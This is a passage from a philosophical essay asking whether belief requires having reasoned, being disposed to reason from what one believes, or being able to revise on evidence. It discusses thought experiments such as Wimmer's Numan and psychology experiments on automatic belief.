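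Broome adds that people who reason in his sense satisfy the taking condition, since being disposed to draw the conclusion, and to find doing so right, is an implicit way of taking the premises to support it. But he thinks Boghossian shouldn't have imposed the condition at the start, because it doesn't fit all reasoning. Suppose Ines intends to make pancakes and so intends to buy eggs. She has reasoned from an end to a means, but she doesn't take the proposition that she will make pancakes to support the proposition that she will buy eggs.

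Valaris keeps the belief about support but denies that it causes the belief in the conclusion. Suppose a detective finds a bloody knife in the garden and works out that, given the knife, the butler must have done it. Valaris says the detective has then finished reasoning and needs no further step to believe that the butler did it, because believing that there is a knife and that the butler's guilt follows from it already amounts to believing that he did it. It would be very odd for the detective to say "There's a knife, and it follows that the butler did it, but I don't believe he did it." It isn't odd to say "This cake is delicious, but I don't want any," and Valaris thinks this is because finding a cake delicious only tends to cause a desire for it.

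This account can't be complete, because the detective must have worked out somehow what follows from the knife, and not all reasoning can rest on earlier reasoning. Valaris says that in the simplest steps, the belief that the premises support the conclusion comes with the inference. A woman who concludes from a snake's species that it is venomous knows what her reason is, and she can't coherently regard it as her reason without thinking it is a good one.

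The weak point in Valaris's view is a case he discusses himself. Someone works out today that one claim follows from another, learns tomorrow that the second claim is true, but doesn't put the two together and so doesn't believe the conclusion. Valaris replies that the two beliefs amount to believing the conclusion only when the person attends to them together in the right way, and he admits that he has no independent account of what that way is. A critic could say that bringing the beliefs together is the step Valaris needed to explain.

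Others, including Wright (2012), would give up the taking condition altogether. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily seem to gain by inference. Broome's account is a good one to use from here on, because it requires little and still excludes the gloomy man.

### Where the premises come from

On any of these accounts, a reasoner starts from claims she already accepts. This causes a problem for the formation requirement, separate from the tortoise problem. If reasoning produced Ines's belief that there is milk, she reasoned from other beliefs. Under the requirement, reasoning must have produced those too, from still earlier beliefs, and so on. But Ines is only about thirty, so she must have had a first belief. She had no earlier beliefs to reason from, so the formation requirement implies that it wasn't a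 belief.

A defender might say that reasoning can begin from a supposition. Someone can suppose that a number is divisible by six, work out that it must be even, and conclude that if a number is divisible by six, it is even. She forms this belief without having to believe that any particular number is divisible by six. Such reasoning could perhaps produce beliefs in logic and mathematics, but it can't produce beliefs about what is in a fridge.

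If the first beliefs are innate, reasoning didn't produce them either. So if reasoning must start from beliefs, nobody could meet the formation requirement for beliefs about the world around them. A defender of the requirement has to find a kind of reasoning that starts from something other than beliefs.

### Seeing as unconscious inference

In the 1860s, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that the visual system makes what he called unconscious inferences. If you close your eyes and press gently on the outer corner of one of them, you see a patch of light near your nose. Light that falls on the outer part of the retina normally comes from the side nearest your nose. Helmholtz thought the visual system treats the pressure in the same way, as if it had reasoned that stimulation in this place has always come from light on that side, so there must be a light there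 now. Knowing how the illusion works doesn't make the patch go away.

Gilbert Harman argued in *Thought* (1973) that perceptual knowledge rests on inference, and that the perceiver usually doesn't notice making it. One of his arguments uses a case in which you seem to see a candle straight ahead of you. You are really seeing the reflection, in a mirror, of a candle off to one side, but another candle happens to be behind the mirror, just where you think one is. Your belief is true and reasonable, but you don't know that a candle is there. Harman explained this by saying that you inferred your belief through a false step, that a candle in that place makes things look as they do.

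We can explain the case without any inference. The candle behind the mirror has nothing to do with your believing that it is there, so you are right by luck. This would be true even if seeing something involved no reasoning.

Three ordinary ways of getting or keeping a belief show how the stricter and looser uses of "reasoning" apply. When Ines sees the milk, her visual system makes an inference in Helmholtz's sense, but by Boghossian's standard she infers nothing about the shape of the carton. Boghossian says it is always appropriate to put "so" before the conclusion of an inference, and Ines has no thought about patterns of light that could come before the "so". He also says we hold people responsible for their reasoning but not for what their visual systems do, though he notes that Susanna Siegel disagrees.

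The step from a carton to milk is less clear. A carton is opaque, and Ines might well say, "There's a carton with some weight in it, so there's milk." If she would, a tacit inference may have produced her belief about the milk. But it is hard to think of anything from which she could have inferred that there was a carton.

Suppose Ines meets Tom's sister at a party and remembers a month later that she is called Petra. On the strict use, Ines normally does no reasoning when she remembers the name, though she would if she had to work it out, for example from a memory that it had something to do with a rock. On the loose use, recalling the name from a face might count as an inference, since the brain has to get from one piece of information to another. But remembering the name cannot have formed her belief that the woman is called Petra, because she has held that belief since Tom introduced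 them at the party.

Ines took Tom's word for his sister's name. Some philosophers, following Hume, think that we believe what people tell us because we have found that people are usually right about such things. On this view, Ines tacitly reasoned that Tom would know his own sister's name. Others, following Thomas Reid, think that we trust people by default and need reasons only to stop trusting them. On this view, she believed Tom without reasoning. She could say "Tom told me" if someone asked why she believes it, but that would show only that she has a reason now, not that she reasoned when she formed the belief.

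Valaris gives a similar example. Someone watching football comes to believe that a goal has just been scored. Her belief depends on what she saw and on her knowledge of the rules, but she never considered whether it was a goal. Valaris says she believes it for a reason without having reasoned, because he uses "reasoning" only for conscious reasoning.

On the loose use, nearly all these beliefs meet the formation requirement. But the states that Ines's visual system works from are either beliefs or something less. If they are beliefs, we can ask what formed them, and the problem about first beliefs returns. If they are something less (philosophers call such states subdoxastic), the requirement is only that every belief come from some processing of information. Hardly anybody denies that, and it rules out almost nothing. In an example from Hilary Kornblith, which Boghossian quotes, a frog sucks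 up rolling pellets of birdshot one after another as if they were flies. The frog's eyes and brain also have to get from patterns of light to something small and moving. If that is reasoning, the requirement doesn't help us decide whether frogs have beliefs.

Kornblith requires more than this, though less than Boghossian does. He counts a process as reasoning if mental states interact because of what they represent. He thinks this excludes the frog and includes the piping plover. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Boghossian replies that the gloomy man's thoughts about fun and suffering also interact because of what they represent. Even if Kornblith is right about the plover, the bird must first have seen the animal, which leaves open how it got its first beliefs.

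### Believing what one merely understands

Some psychologists and philosophers think that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and need mental effort only to reject it. If they are right, the formation requirement is false, and reasoning mostly removes beliefs that people acquired without it.

Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Science of Belief*, contrast two models. On the Cartesian model, a person first entertains an idea without commitment, then makes an effort to accept or reject it. On the Spinozan model, she accepts the idea automatically, and only later rejecting it or endorsing it after consideration takes effort. The models make different predictions about people who are too busy to finish thinking. If the Spinozan model is right, these people should mistake falsehoods for truths but not truths for falsehoods.

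Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in 1990. They told students they would be learning Hopi words, and showed them sentences such as "A monishna is a star." The nouns were invented, so the students couldn't use what they already knew. Shortly after each sentence, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone then sounded, and the students had to press a button as quickly as possible, interrupting whatever they were doing with the word. Afterwards the students had to say which sentences had been true and which false.

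| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences correctly called true | about 55% | about 58% |
| False sentences correctly called false | about 55% | about 35% |

Interruption made the students much worse at remembering the false sentences, but no worse at remembering the true ones. Interrupted students called about a third of the false sentences true, compared with about a fifth when nobody interrupted.

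In 1993, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone tested something that seems closer to belief than remembering a label is. Students read two crime reports that crawled across a screen, knowing that any text in red was false. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and milder in the other. Half the students also had to watch a row of moving digits and press a button whenever they saw a 5. Then all the students recommended prison sentences.

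The students who could concentrate recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about six when they made it seem milder. The students watching the digits recommended about eleven years and about six. So the distracted students added about five years because of statements they had been warned were false.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has built a theory of belief on results like these. In *The Architecture of Belief* (2010), he argues that nobody can consider a proposition without believing it. He describes this as a reflex we can't control. Porot and Mandelbaum add evidence from other experiments, in which people went on believing falsehoods despite being warned beforehand, and became more likely to believe a headline after seeing it once, even if it was preposterous.

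Strangely, this implies that when Ines supposes, to please Tom, that the fridge is empty, she believes it is empty while also believing that there is milk in it. She would deny believing that it is empty. Mandelbaum answers that we can't find out what we believe by looking inward, and have to learn it from what we do. Porot and Mandelbaum also think that people store their beliefs in separate compartments, so inconsistent beliefs may never interact.

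Porot and Mandelbaum call these states beliefs mainly because people draw conclusions from them. *Assimilation and control* (Mandelbaum 2019) uses a well-known puzzle as an example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to say what the ball costs. Most say ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Even people who have to answer at once while remembering a pattern of dots use the prices they read a few seconds before. Mandelbaum concludes that they have new beliefs about the prices. But people can answer the puzzle without believing that the bat exists. They can reason just as quickly from something they are only supposing, so using a claim in an inference doesn't show that they believe it.

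In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov also challenged the experiments themselves. They pointed out that you learn almost nothing from being told it is false that a monishna is a star. A monishna could still be anything else, so there is little to remember. Other statements are informative when false. If I tell you it's false that my neighbour owns any shoes, you will probably remember. When they used statements of this kind, interruption no longer harmed people's memory for which ones were false. This suggests that Gilbert's students found the false sentences hard to store in memory, and not that they had first believed them.

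Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2013) tested how people remember whether statements are true. On the Spinozan model, the mind marks only falsehoods. Their participants read trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Participants who knew beforehand how reliable each source was did better than a control group at remembering which source a statement came from, but only if that source was always right or always wrong. They did equally well with truths and falsehoods, both after twenty minutes and, in a second experiment, after a week. One would expect this if the mind marks truths too.

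Chris Street and Daniel Richardson (2015) found that when people had to choose between "true" and "false", they leaned towards "true", as the Spinozan model predicts. When they could also say they were unsure, the lean disappeared. So some of what looks like automatic belief may be guessing by people who haven't made up their minds.

None of these objections directly addresses the prison sentences. The false statements did influence the distracted students, but a statement can influence a person who doesn't believe it. Lawyers rely on this when they say something outrageous in front of a jury and then withdraw it. The headline results have a similar weakness, since people may find a headline more plausible the second time they see it without having believed it the first time.

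It is therefore doubtful that nobody can consider an idea without believing it. The weaker claim that people often accept what they read or hear, unless they have the time and motive to question it, still stands. That is enough to make the formation requirement hard to defend. The requirement faces difficulties even on the Cartesian model, because people can decide to accept a sentence without inferring it from anything.

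### Reasons that come later

Even if reasoning needn't produce every belief, a narrower claim is that it must produce every belief that someone holds for a reason. Jewell (2015) attributes this view to Harman and argues against it in *Believing for Reasons*.

Suppose a colleague tells Ines that the bakery closes at five, and she believes him. The next day she sees a sign on the bakery door with the same closing time. Then the colleague admits that he was guessing. Ines still believes that the bakery closes at five, but her reason is now the sign, even though she originally formed the belief because of what her colleague told her.

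Harman could reply that Ines reasoned again when she read the sign, and that this later reasoning is what counts. Jewell also rejects modified views of this sort, because he thinks people have a kind of control over their reasons that they can't have over history. For example, Ines can stop relying on the colleague now, but she can't change the fact that she relied on him before.

For the sign to be her reason, it isn't enough that it supports what she believes. Jewell describes someone who has bought nearly all the tickets in a raffle but bases her belief that she will win on a dream. The tickets give her an excellent reason for her belief, but she isn't using it. Nor is it enough for one belief to cause another, as Ines's belief about the milk caused her belief about the dentist.

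Jewell's own answer is that believing something for a reason means exercising a capacity by which one belief keeps another in place. He says this capacity differs from a mere disposition because it has the function of responding to good reasons, and so can work well or badly. It plays no part when thinking about the milk leads Ines to the dentist's note, but it does operate, badly, on the raffle player's dream. To the objection that evolution gave us minds to survive and reproduce, not to respond to good reasons, Jewell replies that a capacity can have both a biological and a cognitive function.

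On this account, Ines can form the belief that there is milk by looking into the fridge, and later come to hold it for reasons. If she remembers at lunch that she bought two cartons yesterday, she may then believe that there is milk partly for that reason. We could test whether she does by telling her that Tom took both cartons to work. The test would depend on what she can do with the belief at lunch, regardless of how she formed it at breakfast.

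## Whether a believer must be able to reason from what it believes

At lunch, Ines can use her belief about the milk to work out many things, such as whether she can make pancakes tonight. She can't reason in this way from the states in her visual system that helped produce the belief. Stich (1978) argued in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that this is one of two differences between beliefs and the subdoxastic states that help cause them. The other is that people can normally say what they believe. If readiness for reasoning is part of what makes a state a belief, then something like the premise requirement is true, and nobody believes *p* without a disposition to reason from *p*.

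### What a stored rule of grammar can't do

People who have never studied grammar can learn from a few examples to sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, though they can't explain how they do it. Their brains presumably store information about the rules of their language, but it would be strange to say that they believe the rules.

Stich also cites experiments in which Bela Julesz showed people random patterns of black and white dots, one pattern to each eye. The patterns were identical, except that Julesz had shifted a section of one of them sideways. People saw that section as nearer or farther than the rest, depending on the direction of the shift. Their visual systems must have registered the mismatch between the patterns, but the people knew nothing about it.

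The person cannot report the information in either case. Someone who believes something will normally say so if asked, and if paralysis keeps her from answering, she will still be aware of the answer. Stich allows that something might block a person's access to a belief, as psychoanalysts suppose, which would be a kind of masking. But he thinks we would be reluctant to call a state a belief if, by its nature, the person could not become aware of it.

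The person can't do much reasoning with the information either. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", or inferentially integrated, because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. English does have the rule, and her brain uses it whenever she listens to someone, but she doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If she read about the rule in a journal and believed what she read, she probably would. Beliefs don't readily produce these isolated states either. A colleague with the right instruments could convince her that a dot falls slightly closer to her nose on one retina than on the other, but this belief wouldn't put her visual system into the state that registers the difference.

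A third example is less clear. E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, after enlarging her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so the information wasn't entirely out of reach. Stich thinks the question would have produced a new belief, much as Tom's pointing at the lid of the carton did for Ines. He again argues from inference. A man who believed that both the pupils and the earlobes were larger in one photograph might conclude that several features were larger. Hess's subjects, whose brains had only registered the pupils, would be unlikely to conclude this.

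Harman would have called all these states beliefs. He traced the inference behind perception back to the stimulation of the retina. Since he held that the perceiver uses these stimulations the way one uses beliefs in inference, he saw some reason to say that the perceiver believes them. But most people know nothing about their retinas. Harman replied that the stimulations are themselves the beliefs, not what the beliefs are about, and that it may be impossible to put what they represent into words.

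Stich thought this reply was a bluff. Any sentence we chose would express something that the perceiver couldn't report and could hardly reason from, so we would be just as reluctant to say she believed it. He preferred to say that inference can involve states that aren't beliefs. This is more than a choice of words, because even if we called all these states beliefs, the ones Ines can report and combine would still differ from the rest and would need a new name.

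Stich's examples support the distinction, but they don't show that a belief must be available for reasoning. The stored rule and the mismatch between the eyes lack both of the features he attributes to beliefs, so either feature might be the one that matters. Stich suspected that the two go together for a reason, but he had no explanation. A better test would be a state that a person can report but can't reason from.

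### Why beliefs might have to supply premises

Ross and Schroeder share the premise requirement with Timothy Williamson, who restricts it to practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Wimmer (2021) quotes Williamson's description of belief as "a sort of state disposed to make the premises of practical reasoning" in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*. Williamson says in *Knowing and believing acting and intending* that people act on what they know when such reasoning goes well, and that beliefs play the same local role in it as knowledge.

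Ross and Schroeder begin from the fact that people have limited time to think. In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. Another train costs $2 but has an even chance of missing his stop, and if it does, he will also have to pay a $5 fine. On average, the second train would cost him $4.50, so he takes the express.

Renzo's calculation leaves out the chance of a mugging, a fare rise or a late train, though he isn't certain none of these will happen. If he tried to include everything, he wouldn't decide before the shop closed. He can't always reason about what to leave out either, because that reasoning would have to leave things out too. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people need automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true.

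This is a good explanation of why people who reason under time pressure would have such dispositions. Ross and Schroeder connect these dispositions with belief by arguing that they explain three familiar facts about it.

- If Ines believes that there is milk and there isn't, she is wrong. If she only thought it 94 per cent likely, an empty fridge wouldn't show that she had made a mistake. Ross and Schroeder say that a believer has a disposition to reason from *p*, so if *p* is false, she has a disposition to reason in a way that gets things wrong.
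- People shouldn't hold a few beliefs that contradict one another. Lewis, with his three beliefs about Nassau Street, risked relying on claims that couldn't all be true.
- People shouldn't believe something unless their evidence clearly favours it over its opposite. A disposition to rely on a claim with weaker support would do more harm than good.

The explanation of why false beliefs are wrong is incomplete, because treating a claim as true in one's reasoning doesn't by itself make one wrong when the claim is false. In *Belief: What is it Good for?*, MacFarlane (2023) imagines someone who decides how to bet on a coin by assuming that it will land heads or tails. If it lands on its edge, she can say that she never ruled this out and was only simplifying her decision. The other two explanations avoid this objection, but they would apply equally to assumptions that someone habitually makes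 without believing them. They explain why a reasoner should be careful about what she relies on, but not what a belief is.

### The woman without a reasoning centre

Wimmer's main counterexample to the premise requirement is an imaginary woman called Numan. She is like an ordinary human, except that separate parts of her brain handle perception, memory, speech and reasoning. A surgeon removes the part that handles reasoning, and no other part has yet taken over its work. Wimmer doesn't say what Numan believes, so suppose she believes there is milk in the fridge.

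After the operation, Numan can still remember that there is milk. She can consciously judge that there is, she says so if someone asks, and she would be surprised to discover that there wasn't. She also acts on the information to get what she wants, except when doing so requires reasoning. She knew about the milk before the operation, and the surgeon did not alter her memory. Wimmer thinks it is hard to deny that she still believes there is milk.

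Unlike Ines under sedation, Numan couldn't reason again unless she had new tissue or her remaining tissue took on new functions. Wimmer concludes that Numan's disposition to reason is lost, not merely masked.

He then has to show that someone with no disposition to reason also has no disposition to treat *p* as true in her reasoning. He compares the word "in" here to its use in "there's Sichuan pepper in mapo tofu", where it means that one thing is part of another. Treating *p* as true in one's reasoning would then be part of an episode of reasoning. Wimmer adds two principles:

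1. If someone has a disposition to do one thing as part of doing another, she has a disposition to do both.
2. If someone has a disposition to do both of two things, she has a disposition to do each of them.

He illustrates these principles with a swimmer, Alice, who has a disposition to swim as part of competing for gold. By the first principle, she has a disposition to swim and compete for gold. By the second, she has a disposition to compete for gold. It would sound contradictory to say that Alice is disposed to swim and compete for gold, but not to compete for gold.

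The principles also fit Barbara Vetter's theory of dispositions. Roughly, a vase is fragile on her theory if it breaks in a few of the possible situations that matter in the context. Alice competes in every situation in which she swims as part of competing, so if there are enough situations in which she swims as part of competing, there are enough in which she competes.

The same two steps apply to reasoning. If Numan had a disposition to treat it as true in her reasoning that there is milk, she would have a disposition to reason and treat it as true that there is milk. She would therefore have a disposition to reason, but she has none. So if she still believes that there is milk, the premise requirement is false.

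A defender might object that Wimmer has left out the trigger. He follows Vetter in assuming that a disposition is defined only by what it is a disposition to do. Others think a disposition also has a trigger, which for fragility is being struck. Perhaps Numan is disposed to treat it as true that there is milk, and reasoning triggers that disposition.

Wimmer answers this with Ryan Wasserman's account of dispositions. On that account, Numan has the disposition if she treats *p* as true in a large enough share of the situations in which the trigger occurs, the laws of nature are the same and she is internally just as she is now. There are no such situations, because nobody with her brain can reason. The share would be 0 divided by 0, which has no value, so she doesn't have the disposition on Wasserman's account either.

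### What if she did reason?

The requirement might instead mean that a believer is disposed to satisfy the conditional "if she reasons, she treats *p* as true". Wimmer considers three versions of this reading.

Logicians count a material conditional as true whenever its first half is false. If the requirement is a material conditional, Numan meets it because she never reasons, and so never reasons without treating it as true that there is milk. A stone meets it for the same reason. This doesn't make the stone a believer, since meeting the requirement is necessary for belief but not sufficient. But the explanations that made the requirement attractive then fail.

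To show this, Wimmer introduces Tuman, who is just like Numan but has no view about whether there is milk. Tuman also meets the requirement, both for the claim that there is milk and for the claim that there isn't. Yet she isn't right or wrong about the milk, and she runs no risk of reasoning from a contradiction. Because both women have the required disposition, it can't explain why only Numan can be wrong.

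A strict conditional, on which a believer *necessarily* treats *p* as true if she reasons, is too strong a requirement for ordinary belief. John may believe *p*, but he could have believed the opposite, and then he would have reasoned without treating *p* as true. We could limit the conditional to possible situations in which John still believes *p*, but in some of these he is too stressed or sleepy for *p* to come to mind, and in others the stakes are so high that he treats it only as likely. A defender could exclude everything that interferes with the disposition, but would then have to say what counts as interference. Otherwise the requirement may be trivial, because any failure to rely on a belief could be put down to interference.

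The third version is a counterfactual, so it concerns what would happen if the person reasoned, in situations as much like the actual one as possible. In Wimmer's counterexample, a wizard has shrunk himself and lives inside you. You are in a dreamless sleep and falsely believe that Liège is in France. Whenever you are about to reason, the wizard removes your false beliefs or replaces them with true ones. So if you reasoned, you wouldn't rely on the claim that Liège is in France, though you believe it now.

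The wizard works like the device in Martin's example, which makes a live wire go dead when something touches it. The wire was live until then, so perhaps the sleeper also has a disposition to rely on his belief about Liège, even though he would lose that disposition before he could use it. The case therefore shows that the counterfactual defines the disposition poorly, but it doesn't show that a believer can lack the disposition. Wimmer presents the case only as a difficulty that defenders of this version need to overcome.

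One advantage of the counterfactual version is that it may distinguish Numan from Tuman. If the surgeon put the missing part back, Numan could presumably use her memory of the milk to plan breakfast, while Tuman would have no such memory. A defender might say that Numan's memory is still ready to supply a premise, just as a key still fits a lock that someone has taken off the door.

But this requirement is about what would happen if someone gave the believer an ability she lacks, whereas the premise requirement was about what she is disposed to do. If we may add whatever brain tissue we like, we could perhaps also connect the linguist's stored rule to the rest of her mind, and then she would reason from that too. A defender would have to explain why restoring Numan's reasoning centre is a fair test of what she believes now, but adding a connection to the linguist's brain is not.

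Another option is to drop the words "in her reasoning". Numan can then meet the requirement if consciously judging that there is milk is enough to treat it as true, but the requirement no longer connects belief with reasoning. A more demanding option requires a believer to be disposed to treat *p* as a premise, even if she can't draw a conclusion from it. Wimmer compares this to writing down the first line of a proof and stopping there. He replies that the surgeon may have removed this ability too. That seems enough to answer the proposal, since Numan would still remember the milk, mention it and be surprised if it were gone.

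### Is fetching the milk already reasoning?

Numan is thirsty and wants some milk. She knows there is milk in the fridge, so she gets up and opens the door. This looks like a small piece of reasoning from an end to a means, like Ines's decision to buy eggs because she intends to make pancakes. If it is reasoning, and one of its premises is that there is milk in the fridge, Numan meets the premise requirement after all.

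Wimmer lets her do only the things that require no reasoning, so he can answer that she doesn't reason her way to the fridge. But if she goes to the fridge out of habit when thirsty, she might go even if she remembered that it was empty, and her behaviour would be poor evidence that she believes there is milk. If instead she goes only when she remembers that there is milk, and would go to the cupboard if she remembered that the milk was there, her memory and desire together guide her. On Broome's account, this is reasoning if the move to the fridge also seems right to her and she would correct it if it didn't.

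On Boghossian's stricter account, Numan needn't be reasoning when she opens the fridge, because she needn't take one thing to support another. MacFarlane also thinks that acting sensibly doesn't require reasoning, which he defines as producing, assessing and criticising reasons. He thinks a dog can have degrees of confidence and act rationally on them without ever reasoning. This supports Wimmer on the fridge case, but MacFarlane adds that the dog has no beliefs. For him, belief is for keeping track of what someone would accept as a reason, mainly so that people can coordinate with one another. If degrees of confidence can explain why Numan opens the fridge, her doing so isn't evidence of belief.

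Her words and feelings may be better evidence. Suppose that Numan resents her flatmate for drinking her milk. MacFarlane holds that resenting someone for doing something requires believing that they did it, so her resentment would show that she has a belief. But he also holds that resenting someone involves taking what they did as a reason for the resentment. If Numan can't take anything as a reason, she can't resent her flatmate, and might only feel cross when she sees him. Wimmer's description leaves open whether she would resent him or only feel cross.

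Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, suggests another way to resist the example. He once used the outputs of deliberation to work out what beliefs are, and now thinks he should have used the inputs. By that standard, much of what Numan does may be irrelevant to whether she believes there is milk, because an ordinary believer's actions often result from deliberation and hers never do. But it would be odd to deny that she believes there is milk when she remembers it, consciously judges that it is there and sincerely says so. Someone who denies that she believes it has already adopted the premise requirement, so they can't use the verdict on Numan to support that requirement.

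The strength of the counterexample therefore depends on what counts as reasoning. If fetching the milk counts, then Numan hasn't entirely lost the ability to reason, and the premise requirement may be true. But it would then be a weak requirement, which many animals would probably meet. If reasoning has to involve taking one thing to support another, Numan is a convincing counterexample.

### Someone who could never reason

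Wimmer supports his claim that Numan believes there is milk partly by pointing out that she believed it before the operation. But she may have the belief only because she was once able to reason from it. If so, a defender of the requirement could say that a believer must be able to reason from the belief, or must have been able to in the past.

We can test this with something Numan learns the morning after the operation, when she opens the fridge and sees orange juice. She remembers it at lunch, says there is some if anyone asks, and is surprised if it is gone by evening. She was never able to reason from this information. But she treats the juice the same way she treats the milk, so if she believes there is milk, it is hard to see why she wouldn't believe there is juice.

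The defender could reply that what matters is that Numan was once able to reason about something. So suppose she has a sister who was born without the part of the brain used for reasoning but otherwise has the abilities Numan has now. It is less obvious that the sister has beliefs. One reason is that a child has to work out what words mean from how people use them, so it is hard to imagine how the sister learned to speak.

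But if we grant that the sister did learn, she also remembers the juice, says that it is there and is surprised when it has gone. If her brain is now exactly like Numan's, it would be strange for one of them to believe that there is juice and the other not to, merely because a surgeon once operated on Numan. The same difficulty arose with Kai and the neighbour, who had read the same page about snails. So Numan's past makes the example easier to accept, but probably isn't what makes her a believer.

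### Ordinary believers

Wimmer argues against the claim that it is impossible to believe something without being disposed to reason from it. He says most of his examples are too unusual to refute weaker claims, and he leaves open whether a version about normal circumstances is true. One such version might be that in every possible world relevantly like ours, everyone who believes *p* is disposed to reason from it.

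This claim would be much harder to refute with a wizard, but a real patient with Numan's abilities would refute it, since whatever is actual is possible in a world like ours. A still weaker claim is that beliefs normally come with this disposition, just as hearts normally pump blood, though a heart in a jar doesn't. This allows for Numan, and it may be all that Ross and Schroeder's explanations need. If most beliefs are ready to serve as premises, people have good reason to keep their beliefs consistent and well supported, even if a few of those beliefs could never be premises. But if the disposition is only normal, we can't conclude that a creature lacks beliefs simply because it can't reason.

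The weaker claim leaves open how ready for reasoning a normal belief has to be. Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, points out that even beliefs people can put into words don't always combine. Someone who can spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter word ending in "-eny". She may also be able to spell "many", "tiny", "pony" and "puny" without ever concluding from these words and "deny" that each of the five vowels can come before "-ny" in an English word. So at most, a belief must be ready to combine with enough of a person's other beliefs, not with all of them.

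States that guide action without speech can meet this weaker condition too. Marley-Payne describes a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, then two hard shots to the other side. Nadal could only hit a weak return, and Federer won the point with a sharply angled shot. Federer's play drew on the ball's position and on what he knew of Nadal's speed and his own abilities, but it was too fast for conscious deliberation.

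Another of Marley-Payne's examples is Ben, who hears that roadworks have closed the bridge he crosses on his way to work. He says that he will have to go the long way round, but the next morning he sets off towards the bridge. He has brought his dry cleaning, because the cleaner's is on the old route, and if he wanted a bagel he would change his route to pass the deli. The state that leads him towards the bridge is more than a reflex, because it combines with his other information to guide what he does, though he would deny that the bridge is open.

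These cases count against Stich's suggestion that being able to report a state goes together with being able to reason from it. Federer and Ben act on information that combines with much else they know, though neither consciously goes through it and Ben doesn't agree with it. Numan can report that there is milk but can't combine this with anything.

If both states that guide Ben are beliefs, he has contradictory beliefs about the bridge. Keith Frankish, in a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, suggests that people have two fairly separate systems, one for conscious reflection and one that works without it, and that a belief needs to combine only with others in the same system. Marley-Payne replies that beliefs fall into more than two groups, since what people say can also conflict with what they picture, and their snap judgements can conflict with their considered ones. He prefers to say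 that people believe things relative to a task. For the purpose of telling a colleague about his journey, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, and for the purpose of driving to work, he believes that it is open. On this view, Numan could believe that there is milk, for the purpose of answering a question about it, even though she can't use that belief to plan breakfast.

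## Whether a believer must be able to change its mind on evidence

Numan can't plan breakfast, but if she opened the fridge and found the milk gone, she would presumably stop saying there was some. Ines, by contrast, can plan pancakes, but seeing the bare shelf doesn't weaken her fixation. If the revision requirement is true, her fixation isn't a belief, however well she reasons from it.

### From "ought" to "can"

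Helton argues from two premises that believers must be able to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. She requires only the ability. Many philosophers also hold that believers are strongly inclined to follow the evidence, but Helton doesn't rely on this, because psychologists have found that people often keep a view even after the evidence no longer supports it.

1. If someone believes *p* and has strong evidence against it, which nothing else she knows cancels out, then rationally she ought to revise her belief.
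2. If someone rationally ought to revise a state of mind, she can revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.

It follows that anyone who believes *p* and has such counter-evidence is able to revise the belief, by dropping it, suspending it or holding it less firmly. A view can still be a belief if the person who holds it never meets counter-evidence, provided that she would revise it if she did. Views that no evidence could count against, such as that nothing is both round and square, automatically meet this requirement.

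Other considerations can outweigh the "ought" in the first premise. If a shop's camera shows a woman's daughter stealing, loyalty might require the woman to keep believing the girl's denial. Helton claims only that the woman would still have a rational obligation to revise her belief, even though loyalty overrode it.

Inferring how things are from how they ought to be looks suspicious. An earlier version of the argument, Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, appeared online with two commentaries, and in one of them Neil Van Leeuwen compared it to an argument about a dog. Suppose the dog's owners say that it ought to come when they call. If "ought" implies "can", then the dog can come when they call, so it must be able to hear them. But we should find out whether the dog can hear by testing its hearing, and only then decide what to expect of it.

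Helton replied that she does look at the facts, and that she would give up her view if it turned out that people could revise few of their states of mind. In the later paper, she illustrates this with a parallel argument that she rejects, which says that people ought to form their beliefs on good evidence, so they can, so any state that they can't form in this way isn't a belief. If Mandelbaum is right that people automatically believe whatever they consider, this argument would imply that they have hardly any beliefs. Helton concludes that no rule requires people to form their beliefs on good evidence.

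She keeps the rule about revising beliefs because people can evidently revise a great deal. In one experiment she cites, people who had a view on taking drugs to improve a healthy mind or body chose one of eight arguments to read. Without prompting, they tended to choose one that agreed with them, and their views hardly changed. When the experimenters encouraged them to read one from the other side, their views became more moderate.

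This answers Van Leeuwen's worry about people in general. It helps less with a single odd case, such as Ines's fixation, because people's ability to revise most of their views doesn't show whether the rule applies to a view that someone can't revise.

### Duties that nobody can choose to fulfil

One objection to the first premise is that people can't believe things at will, and nobody has a duty to do what isn't under their voluntary control. Helton argues that some duties concern things we can't do at will. She takes no side on whether belief is voluntary.

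Someone who has needlessly hurt a friend ought to feel remorse. Acting sorry isn't enough, because if the friend found out he was pretending, she would have a new reason to be hurt. But people probably can't produce such feelings on demand. Even if someone offered you a large sum to feel grateful to a person you had always loathed, you might well be unable to do it.

Helton thinks we blame people for things that show what they care about, whether or not they could choose them. A spiteful kick shows that the kicker cares too little about other people, but a kick during a seizure doesn't. Similarly, keeping a belief despite good evidence against it can show that someone cares too little about the truth. Being able to do something also doesn't require being able to do it at will. People can fall asleep and recognise a friend's voice, though they do neither by deciding to.

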